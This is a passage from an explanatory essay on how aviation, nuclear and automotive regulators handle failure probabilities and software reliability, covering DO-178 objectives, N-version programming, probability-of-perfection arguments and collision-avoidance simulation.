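The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of independence. Engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for anything that could damage nearby equipment. They trace the effects of outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for errors in design, manufacturing or maintenance that could affect both channels. If they cannot show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as one failure.

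### What a low probability cannot excuse

The old single-failure rule still applies. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. A leak that disables both control channels would normally break this rule, even if engineers could show that it happened only once in a trillion hours. According to the FAA's history, the one-in-a-billion limit never applied to catastrophic single failures.

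There is a narrow exception for a failure so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not happen. Manufacturers may not use probabilistic methods to argue for this exception. If a regulator excused a single failure because its estimated probability was low enough, safety would depend entirely on that estimate. With two independent safeguards, the aircraft may survive even if the estimate for one of them is badly wrong.

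Current rules also set separate limits on failures that can stay hidden for more than one flight. A worked example in the FAA's circular has seven combinations of failures that lead to the same catastrophe. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion for a flight of two and a half hours, or 0.9 in a billion per hour, which is within the overall limit. But the design breaks the limits on hidden failures. One component can stay broken unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, and its chance of failing in that time is 1 in 250, when the limit is 1 in 1,000. In another combination, a hidden failure leaves the aircraft one further failure from catastrophe, and that second failure happens once in 50,000 hours, twice as often as the rules allow.

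The FAA still calls the numbers "aids to engineering judgment", as it did in 1988, and says that meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. If experience shows that a failure can occur, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough. But for a simple, conventional system with a good service record, the FAA may accept engineering judgment without a calculation.

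### Where regulators had no good figure

The FAA concedes that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, so it asks manufacturers to be conservative. Figures for operating conditions can be even less certain. The circular lists probabilities that manufacturers may use for events such as strong winds and cargo fires. It gives two values for the chance that a flight will need its stall warning, which tells pilots that the wings are about to lose lift: 1 in 100, from "in-service observation", and 4 in a million, from a Dutch research centre. An engineer who multiplied the chance of a broken stall warning by the second value instead of the first would calculate a risk 2,500 times lower for the same aircraft.

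The FAA does not ask for a probability for some events. It considers it infeasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes. Engineers may assume that the crew responds correctly if a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew. The FAA also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to define suitable scenarios. For this equipment, it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead.

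The FAA has kept the Concorde-era values because it considers the safety record in service acceptable. It credits that record to fail-safe design and the combination of numbers and judgment, so we can't tell from the record how much the numbers contributed. (A later section considers other explanations.) Vincent also points out that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions behind an assessment stay valid throughout an aircraft's life. Investigators may revisit those assumptions after an accident, but Vincent argues that manufacturers should continually test them against data from everyday flights.

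## Why did aviation refuse a failure rate for software?

A fault tree needs a probability for every component, and airlines can supply one for a pump or a relay because they have seen many of them fail. By the late 1980s software was taking over jobs from such components. The Airbus A320 depended on digital systems to stay in the air, yet Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitted in a remark reprinted in *Design for Validation* that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. The rules allowed each catastrophic failure condition about once in a billion hours, but the aviation industry's software standard doesn't require anyone to show that a program meets that figure.

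### One failure in ten billion hours

Software can have a failure rate even though it never wears out, because its inputs keep changing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, turned this into a formula. If each input sets off a fault with probability *p*, and the program handles *K* inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

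1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ ≈ *Ktp*.

A flight control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, it can fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a single failure in a program that fails, on average, once every ten billion hours. With ten copies running at once, testers would wait about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. Fault-tolerant flight computers cost so much that testers could rarely afford more than ten, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate. By the rule of three, ten copies would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is that low. The aviation limit of one failure per billion hours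 is ten times looser, but the same test would still take about 34,000 years.

Testing takes so long largely because the software receives so many inputs. If testing one input takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs about 1.1 million years of testing on a single copy before the first expected failure. A program that receives one input an hour needs 32 years. One that receives an input a month needs only 16 days, but aircraft software needs sensor readings far more often than that.

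### Extrapolating from the bugs already found

Since the early 1970s, researchers had been developing reliability-growth models. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and run it again. The model fits a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures, and is meant to predict how reliable the latest version is without a long test of that version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one of them, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six versions, and on the fitted curve each fix cut it to about a quarter. If that pace continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would show itself only once in about 100 trillion inputs, so testers would need 340,000 years to find it. The other programs were little better:

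| Program | Bugs to remove | Years to find the last one | Years for a slow system under fast testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 23 | 340,000 | 42 |
| B1 | 25 | 330,000 | 66 |
| A2 | 17 | 150,000 | 31 |
| B2 | 9 | 45,000 | 19 |
| A3 | 58 | 680,000 | 66 |
| B3 | 25 | 530,000 | 32 |

The last column is for a system that receives one input a minute, has a target of one failure in a billion hours and can be tested at a thousand times its normal speed. All these figures depend on the curve staying accurate far beyond the data, which nobody can check.

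*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in test records from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total time on test was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, possibly a worse one, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run without failures.

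Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how failure-free testing should change an assessor's beliefs. Someone who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for *t* hours without a failure should give it an even chance of lasting another *t* hours. Such an assessor would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of surviving a billion more. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants to claim an even chance of surviving a million, must more or less believe that claim before the test begins.

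The developers' track record gives only limited support for such a belief. Suppose that a company has used the same method on *n* projects and that every product reached the required reliability. If we again start from no opinion, the probability that the next product will also reach it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new product falls short. The calculation is generous to the company because it assumes we know that the ten earlier products were reliable enough.

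### Three programs and a vote

Engineers multiply failure rates for redundant hardware, but they can't do this for two copies of one program, because both copies contain the same bugs. In 1978 researchers therefore proposed N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter passes on the majority answer. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, described rules for isolating the teams to make their work as independent as possible.

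Suppose each of three versions of a program runs once a second and fails on one execution in a million. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli pointed out that without independence, the chance of such a joint failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. According to Butler and Finelli's summary, the experiment ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of the inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than independent programs would. The data rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

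This can happen even if the teams don't copy each other, because some inputs are harder to handle than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explain. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that a version fails on 7% of those and never on the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 0.07%, as in the experiment. If two such versions failed independently, they would both fail on about 1 input in 2 million. But because the same inputs are hard for both, they both fail on about 1 in 20,000, a hundred times as often.

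Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson wrote that some of these critics had misdescribed it, and that the method's claims to very high reliability were still unproven. Les Hatton later used the same data to argue for the method. He found that a majority vote among three versions made failures five to nine times rarer, according to Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). That is a real benefit, but failures would have been nearly 500 times rarer if the versions had failed independently.

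More experiments could not have shown that versions of aircraft software fail independently. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million. Testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli concluded that an experiment can disprove independence in unreliable programs but can never establish it in programs reliable enough to fly.

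European and American regulators still disagreed about separate versions in 2022. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European agency EASA would not accept a careful development process as the only protection against a total loss of flight controls, though it did not require separately written software. Cost used to be another obstacle, since *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models write programs cheaply. The objection about hard inputs remains even when cost is no longer an obstacle.

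### Seventy-one objectives

RTCA, an American body that brings manufacturers and regulators together to write standards, published its first guidance on aircraft software, DO-178, in 1982. An early edition records that RTCA's committees examined ways to estimate the probability of errors left after verification, and decided that these "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" at the level aviation needs. DO-178C, the current edition, completed in 2011, contains a similar passage and also warns safety analysts not to treat a software level as a failure rate.

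The level depends on the worst effect that a failure of the software could have, and it determines how many objectives the developers have to meet. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts the objectives in DO-178B, the 1992 edition, and Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, those in DO-178C:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate for that effect, per flight hour | Objectives, DO-178B | Objectives, DO-178C |
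|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 28 | 26 |

The objectives concern correctness. Developers must write down the requirements, trace each one to the code and to a test, and review the results. At higher levels, people outside the development team must do more of the checks. Level A also requires unusually thorough testing. If the code deploys the spoilers when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Like chip designers' simulations, these tests don't represent ordinary use, so they don't provide a failure rate.

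This leaves a puzzle, which Rushby calls a conundrum. Between level B and level A the standard adds two objectives, while the acceptable failure rate falls by a factor of 100. Why should two more pieces of evidence that a program is correct make it fail a hundred times less often? DO-178C offers no explanation. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument that its drafters must have had in mind, and found the reasons linking evidence to conclusions difficult to discern. Littlewood and Strigini were blunter. They took the standard's position to be that software needs a very low failure probability, that nobody can demonstrate one, and that regulators will therefore make do with "some other, insufficient method". (The next section examines an answer to the puzzle that Rushby and Littlewood developed.)

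"Correct" here also means only that the program does what its requirements specify. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines when fuel stopped reaching them. Both of its fuel control computers had faults. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, which could not send commands, and kept the backups off because the two computers had not both failed completely. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Rushby cites this as an example of software that was correct but imperfect, and traces essentially all software failures in flight to bad requirements.

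Refusing to give a number also causes problems elsewhere in the safety assessment, because analysts still have to enter something for the software in their fault trees. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a common habit of entering an absurdly low figure, such as 10⁻³¹. Suppose an accident happens if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third component fails. The backup fails with probability 1 in 100 and the third component with probability 1 in 100,000. With 10⁻³¹ entered for the program, almost all the risk seems to come from the third component, so engineers will work on that. But if the program really fails 1 time in 100, the program and backup are ten times as likely to cause the accident by both failing as the third component is, and the engineers should have worked on one of them instead.

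### What a proof can replace

DO-178B allowed formal methods as an alternative way to meet its objectives, but it often used the word "test" where it meant verification. A company that proved a property of its code therefore had trouble getting the regulator to accept the proof as meeting part of a requirement (known as certification credit), and might have to run the tests anyway. In 2011 RTCA added a formal methods supplement, DO-333, which regulators recognised in 2013 along with DO-178C.

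As Rushby describes it, the supplement allows credit for formal analysis on two conditions. The model must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real software could do wrong, and the analysis must be sound, meaning that it may raise false alarms but never misses an error. A tool whose results let a company skip other checks must pass stricter scrutiny than an ordinary testing tool.

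Read literally, the second condition excludes the hash compaction that chip designers accepted. A model checker with a 0.13% chance of skipping a state can miss an error, and the condition makes no exception for small probabilities. The supplement therefore brought proofs into aircraft certification as exact guarantees, although the industry calculates probabilities for nearly everything else on board.

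### Why reactors are easier

Britain's nuclear industry does assign software a probability of failure, and checks it by testing. A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when it detects a dangerous condition, such as excessive temperature. The relevant measure is its probability of failure on demand, meaning the probability that it fails when called on. Real demands may come a year apart, but testers can simulate one, reset the system and simulate the next. This is the slow system that Butler and Finelli found easy to test.

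If safety software handles about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure, the usual formula gives 99% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. Showing fewer than 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free simulations. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, draft British guidance told assessors never to assume that safety software was more reliable than 1 failure in 10,000 emergencies, so a plant that needed more protection would have to get the rest from something other than the software.

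The Sizewell B power station in Suffolk followed this approach. Its whole protection system was allowed to fail in at most 1 of 10 million demands. Because a hard-wired secondary system backed up the software, the software's own target was 1 in 1,000, which was modest enough to test. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) says that statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the software met this target.

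Faster computers have since made it practical to run many more tests. Ashmore's team, at a British defence laboratory, ran 320 tests a second on one processor core for a control algorithm already in service. At that speed, a 32-core machine could finish the 4.6 million tests needed for a claim of 1 in a million in under eight minutes. For software that runs continuously, the equivalent is 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore thought barely plausible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed the faster testing but warned that the remaining doubt then shifts to the test equipment. Running more tests does not reduce the risk that the simulated hardware differs from the real hardware, or that the program that marks the answers accepts a wrong one.

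### A hundred million quiet hours

Outside aviation, many industries follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. An annex has a table of how many failure-free hours or demands would support each of the standard's four safety integrity levels. Companies like the table because it seems to let them justify reusing old software by its record, an argument known as "proven in use".

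*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a typical case. A company wants to use an existing operating system for a function at the second-highest safety level, which allows one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 46 million hours without a failure, and the company has logs of about 100 million. Ladkin and Littlewood reject the argument because the formula requires the new inputs to follow exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Some programs have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If the old users never sent that combination and the new application sends it now and then, the program will fail now and then, however many hours were logged without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood could not see how anyone would demonstrate that the distributions were identical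 for an operating system, where even the exact timing of events matters.

The aviation industry has been under pressure to accept such records too. In 2021 an RTCA committee was drafting guidance on ready-made software and service history. This alarmed Daniels and Tudor, who attacked statistical arguments about software in general. Tudor had already told Littlewood on a mailing list that a program "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't" (*Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, 2015).

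Their 2022 paper gives the example of a program with a 16-bit counter, which can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. Another program, which mishandles 29 February, could start on 1 March 2016, run correctly for 35,040 hours and fail on 29 February 2020. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour is evidence of how one copy will behave over a week.

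Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples misapply the method they are meant to discredit. Trials must be independent, so testers have to reset the counter before each one. The date is an input to the calendar program, and no statistical model gives confidence about an input nobody has tried. Littlewood and Strigini called the failure to sample dates a textbook mistake.

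These replies are mathematically right, but testers can sample dates only if they know that the program depends on the date. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves describe a developer who wrongly assured assessors that a program made no use of GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. It is much easier to list everything that affects a small shutdown device, which starts each trial from the same state, than everything that affects an operating system.

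Daniels and Tudor proposed relying on the DO-178 standard and on formal methods backed by testing. They pointed to nearly 30 years in which no airliner in passenger service had been lost because software developed under the standard failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini replied that this is also a statistical argument, and a loose one. To make it rigorous, Daniels and Tudor would have to show how many systems had achieved a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and that following the standard was the reason. The record also counts only failures to implement requirements, so it leaves out the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which, as Daniels and Tudor acknowledge, the software did what its requirements specified.

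## Can a proof of correctness be turned into a probability?

In 2000 Bev Littlewood suggested why meeting two more objectives might justify expecting aircraft software to fail a hundred times less often. Developers and verifiers try to remove every dangerous fault, so extra checks should make an assessor more confident that none is left. That confidence is a probability, which the assessor can use to calculate other probabilities.

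*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls software "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, even if it has trivial bugs. A correct program may not be perfect, because it can still fail dangerously if its requirements are wrong. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that similar teams could have written for the same job with the same methods. The probability of perfection is the fraction of those programs that are perfect. Since nobody can write and test them all, the figure in a real assessment is a degree of belief.

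### From imperfection to failure

Let *q* be the probability that the software is imperfect, and *f* the probability that it fails on a given demand, such as a reactor emergency, if it is imperfect. Perfect software never fails, so

P(failure) = (1 − *q*) × 0 + *q* × *f* = *qf*.

Since *f* is at most 1, the failure probability is at most *q*. If an assessor puts the chance that the software is imperfect at 1 in 1,000, the chance of failure on a demand is at most 1 in 1,000, even if imperfect software always fails. If tests also show that an imperfect version would fail on at most 1 demand in 100, the bound drops to 1 in 100,000.

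The bound *q* also holds for any length of service. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, give the example of an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights over its life. A critical system that fails on 1 flight in 10 million has a 30% chance of failing at least once in that time. If the assessor is 90% sure that the system is perfect, the chance of any failure is at most 10%. For a car model that makes 3 billion trips, even a failure rate of one in a billion trips gives about a 95% chance of at least one failure.

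But a 90% probability that software is perfect doesn't indicate how bad it might be if it isn't. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, for example, had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission. Bertolino and Strigini therefore want realistic tests as well as proofs, because even a single test can expose such a fault.

### One complex channel and one simple one

The idea grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor had two protection systems, either of which could shut it down. The main one had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software was perfect. The hard-wired backup was much simpler and might have had no design faults.

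Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby reason as follows:

1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives. Someone who already knows A's failure probability learns nothing more about whether A will fail on this demand by discovering that B is imperfect. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

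If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in a million.

Engineers can't multiply two failure rates in the same way, because the same demands tend to be hard for both channels. Imperfection is a property of the whole program, so it doesn't vary from one demand to the next. The third step also allows for B failing on exactly the demands on which A fails.

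Many aircraft systems have a similar design, in which a simple monitor checks a complex channel and raises an alarm if the channel behaves incorrectly. Aviation guidelines suggest that a level C channel with a level A monitor can count as a level A system, and Rushby thinks the theorem could justify this. But the theorem applies only to failures to act. A monitor can also raise a false alarm and take a working system out of service, a risk that a single channel would not have.

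### Doubts that affect both channels

In practice, an assessor doesn't know either probability exactly, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the job and therefore trust B less.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the job. Each probability is 1 in 10,000 if they did and 91 in 10,000 if they didn't. Both still average 1 in 1,000, but their product averages about 8.3 in a million, more than eight times the earlier answer of 1 in a million.

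Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* that something defeats both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. They assume that the system always fails in that case. If *a* and *b* are the assessor's average figures for A and B otherwise, then

P(failure) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *a* × *b*.

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, works through an example where *a* and *b* are each 1 in 1,000. It sets *C* at 1 in 100,000, the lowest figure that the British nuclear industry accepts for common causes of failure. The result is 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the simple product. Even if engineers make both channels ten times better, the result hardly changes, because almost all of it comes from *C*. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that this limits what anyone can claim, and describe the Airbus A340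 fuel emergency of 2005 as essentially a common-cause failure.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that doesn't require an assessor's beliefs about A and B to be independent. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor can then be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. The rule doesn't limit the failure rate for the other 15%.

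In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood argue that beliefs about whether each of the two channels will miss deadlines can be independent. Engineers measure channel A's timing and calculate channel B's worst-case timing from its code, so an error in one method need not affect the other. But Burns and Littlewood assume that the deadlines themselves are right, which leaves out an obvious mistake that the two channels could share.

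### How a proof can mislead

A formal proof is some of the strongest evidence for perfection, but Rushby lists several ways in which it can mislead an assessor.

Wrong requirements appear to cause most failures of safety-critical systems. The requirements for a simple monitor come directly from the safety case for the whole system, so a mistake in them undermines that safety case as well as the monitor. An assessor can include doubt about the requirements in *C*.

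Engineers may also make mistakes when they turn the requirements into formal statements. If the statements contradict one another, a prover can derive anything from them, but engineers can rule this out by constructing an example that satisfies them all. Consistent statements may still not mean what the engineers intended. Researchers once ran automated checks on specifications that people had written without such tools, in a notation called Z, and found flaws in most of them. Rushby recommends checking a specification by trying to prove things that should follow from it, or by running it as a program.

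The formal model can also differ from the machine. Engineers might prove an algorithm correct and then translate it into code by hand, or assume exact square roots when the processor rounds them. They can look for these differences by generating tests from the specification and running them on the real hardware.

Finally, the proof tool might accept a false theorem. Some provers reduce this risk by passing every step through a small core program. One prover, HOL Light, has a core of about 400 lines, which has been proved sound in a stronger version of the prover. All the major tools have had bugs, but in 2009 Rushby knew of no false result that had been used in a larger project.

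To show how an assessor might weigh these hazards, Rushby starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the simple channel is imperfect. Faults in the proof tool account for about 1 in 100,000, and mistakes in the formal statements and gaps in the analysis account for the rest. Rushby also thinks careful checking could justify about 1 in 10,000 for each of these two larger concerns, but together they would add up to twice the original total.

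The weights come from Rushby's own experience, and better evidence would be hard to get. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a developer's track record puts the chance that the next product is imperfect at 1 in (*n* + 2) after *n* perfect ones. To justify 1 in 10,000 this way, a company would need to have made about 10,000 perfect products.

Fetzer had raised very similar concerns in 1988. Rushby accepts that the hazards exist, but argues that engineers only need to reduce them enough to meet the level of risk people accept for the system.

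### Adding a record of success

Conservative Bayesian inference combines an assessor's belief that a system is perfect with the system's record of operation. Bayes' rule normally requires the assessor to say how likely every possible failure rate is, which few people could justify. The conservative version needs only one or two beliefs and finds the worst result consistent with them.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved a theorem of this kind. Let *P* be the probability of perfection before testing. After *t* independent demands without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* is at least the smallest value, over all *f* between 0 and 1, of

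[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *f*)ᵗ⁺ˢ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *f*)ᵗ].

The value is smallest when *f* is moderate, because software with a high failure rate would almost certainly have failed already, and software with a very low one will probably survive the next *s* demands.

If *P* is 50% and the software has survived 1,000 demands, the probability that it survives another 1,000 is at least 83%. That minimum assumes that the software, if it can fail, has the failure rate that makes the prediction worst, about 1 in 1,100. With the same record and no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's earlier calculation gave only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. If *P* is 90%, the probability is at least 97% for the next 1,000 demands and about 93% for the next 10,000. The probability of continued survival never falls below 90%, however long the software runs.

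*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this theorem to explain how aircraft certification works. A new airliner type might make 1,000 test flights, far too few to predict how it will perform over the more than 100 million flights a successful type can make. But when regulators approve a new type, they only need confidence in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If there are no failures in those months, that record supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

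A starting belief that only looks cautious can be dangerous. Suppose an assessor gives perfection a 50% chance and treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely if the software is imperfect. Imperfect software would then fail on half of all demands on average, which seems a harsh assumption. But software that bad would soon fail in testing, so 1,000 demands without a failure raise the chance of surviving another 1,000 to 99.95%, whereas the theorem guarantees only 83%.

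### Cars that have not yet killed anyone

Perfection is too strong a claim for a whole car, because a tyre can burst even if the software is flawless. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a very low target rate instead. The assessor gives a probability θ that the car meets a target of ε fatalities per mile. After *n* miles without a fatality, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than some limit *p* is at least

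θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

This describes the worst case, in which a car that meets the target only just does so and any other car is only just above the limit. Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the US rate for human drivers in 2013, 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, and ε at a hundredth of that. The formula then gives the distance a car needs to drive without a fatality to reach 95% confidence:

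| Belief beforehand that the car meets the target | Miles needed without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The rule of three requires 275 million miles of driving. The belief therefore greatly reduces the driving needed only if the assessor already thinks the car probably meets a target a hundred times better than human drivers. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety system that stops the car without using machine learning, since engineers could verify it by conventional methods.

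Software updates complicate the argument. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the company then updates the car's software. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version needed, because the assessor has no separate reason to believe that the new version meets the target.

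The method also depends on detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a car should intervene, for example by braking. The software can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. They found that if the logs record that the software made a mistake but not which kind, even an assessor who tries to be cautious may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

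### Where the first number comes from

Critics can fairly ask how anyone arrives at a 90% belief. Bertolino and Strigini wanted assessors to look at how many similar programs a company had produced and how many of those had turned out to have no defects. They conceded that there were usually too few programs, that the programs were often not similar enough, and that nobody was collecting the statistics.

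Fifteen years later, Strigini and Povyakalo still found little general evidence about how well development methods work. They also doubted that expert judgment could make up for this. Weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they soon find out whether they were right, but a software expert sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (2015), Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues did not claim that the numbers in their examples were realistic.

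This is a serious weakness, but leaving out the number doesn't remove it. A regulator who accepts software because it met 71 objectives is also relying on a belief about what those objectives achieve.

Another objection is that complex software is never perfect. Bertolino and Strigini agree that a word processor or a large telephone exchange has almost no chance of being free of defects. They find a claim of perfection plausible for a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or when the claim covers only one kind of failure that a proof rules out. Rushby and colleagues go much further by applying the idea to airliner software in general, where the evidence for perfection is weaker.

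A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because an operator whose supposedly flawless product failed would normally withdraw it and investigate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues' *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* adapts the two-channel argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure rate may be above zero but too small for testing to detect.

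Regulators don't appear to have relied on a probability of perfection. In 2013 Strigini and Povyakalo wrote that many researchers had argued for using claims of correctness this way but practitioners had not adopted the idea. A year later, Rushby and colleagues were still proposing to ask certifiers whether they found the theory plausible. One question they suggested was how many of 100 systems that had met a certain group of objectives would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) presents conservative Bayesian inference as a way to reduce road testing to a feasible amount if the assessor already has fairly high confidence in the vehicle, but this is guidance for templates, not an approval.

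## When did simulation count as evidence for certifying aircraft systems?

Engineers have used Monte Carlo simulation since the early 1980s to certify airborne collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They run a model many times under randomly drawn conditions to estimate probabilities, which regulators have accepted as evidence. Weinert, Edwards and colleagues (2024) report in *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling* that regulators and standards bodies now use these simulations extensively. In real flights, the randomness comes mostly from what pilots do. Designers can't control that, so they estimate it from radar records.

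The system in service, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is mandatory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that report altitude. If it predicts a dangerously close pass within about half a minute, it issues an advisory such as "Climb, climb".

Midair collisions are too rare for anyone to judge a new version of a collision avoidance system by its accident record. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet transports at about one per 100 million flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a new version was no worse would take 300 million flight hours without a collision. Flight tests cover only a few situations.

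### Turning radar records into encounters

Simulated aircraft have to approach each other in the ways that real ones do. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, describe how MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a model of such encounters for American airspace:

1. Software joins radar reports into flight tracks and picks out pairs of aircraft that came close enough for a collision avoidance system to react.
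2. It sorts each aircraft's vertical speed, rate of turn and acceleration into bands.
3. It counts how often one band follows another. If level aircraft at a certain altitude began to descend in the next step in 50 of 10,000 cases, the model gives that change a probability of 0.5%.
4. To create a new encounter, a program draws a starting situation and then draws each aircraft's movements step by step.

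The first American encounter model, from 1984, used 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites and covered only vertical movement. It supported the decision to require TCAS in the United States. The new model used 393,077 encounters from 24 million flight hours and allowed its aircraft to change course repeatedly.

Even that much data can't show how every variable depends on every other. In a companion model of aircraft flying without air traffic control, modeling every dependency would have meant estimating about 7.7 million probabilities. The researchers used a statistical score to choose which dependencies to keep, and ended up with 9,296 probabilities. Keeping too many dependencies leaves too few observations to estimate each probability, but dropping too many loses real patterns, such as the rarity of fast turns combined with fast climbs.

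### What the risk ratio measures

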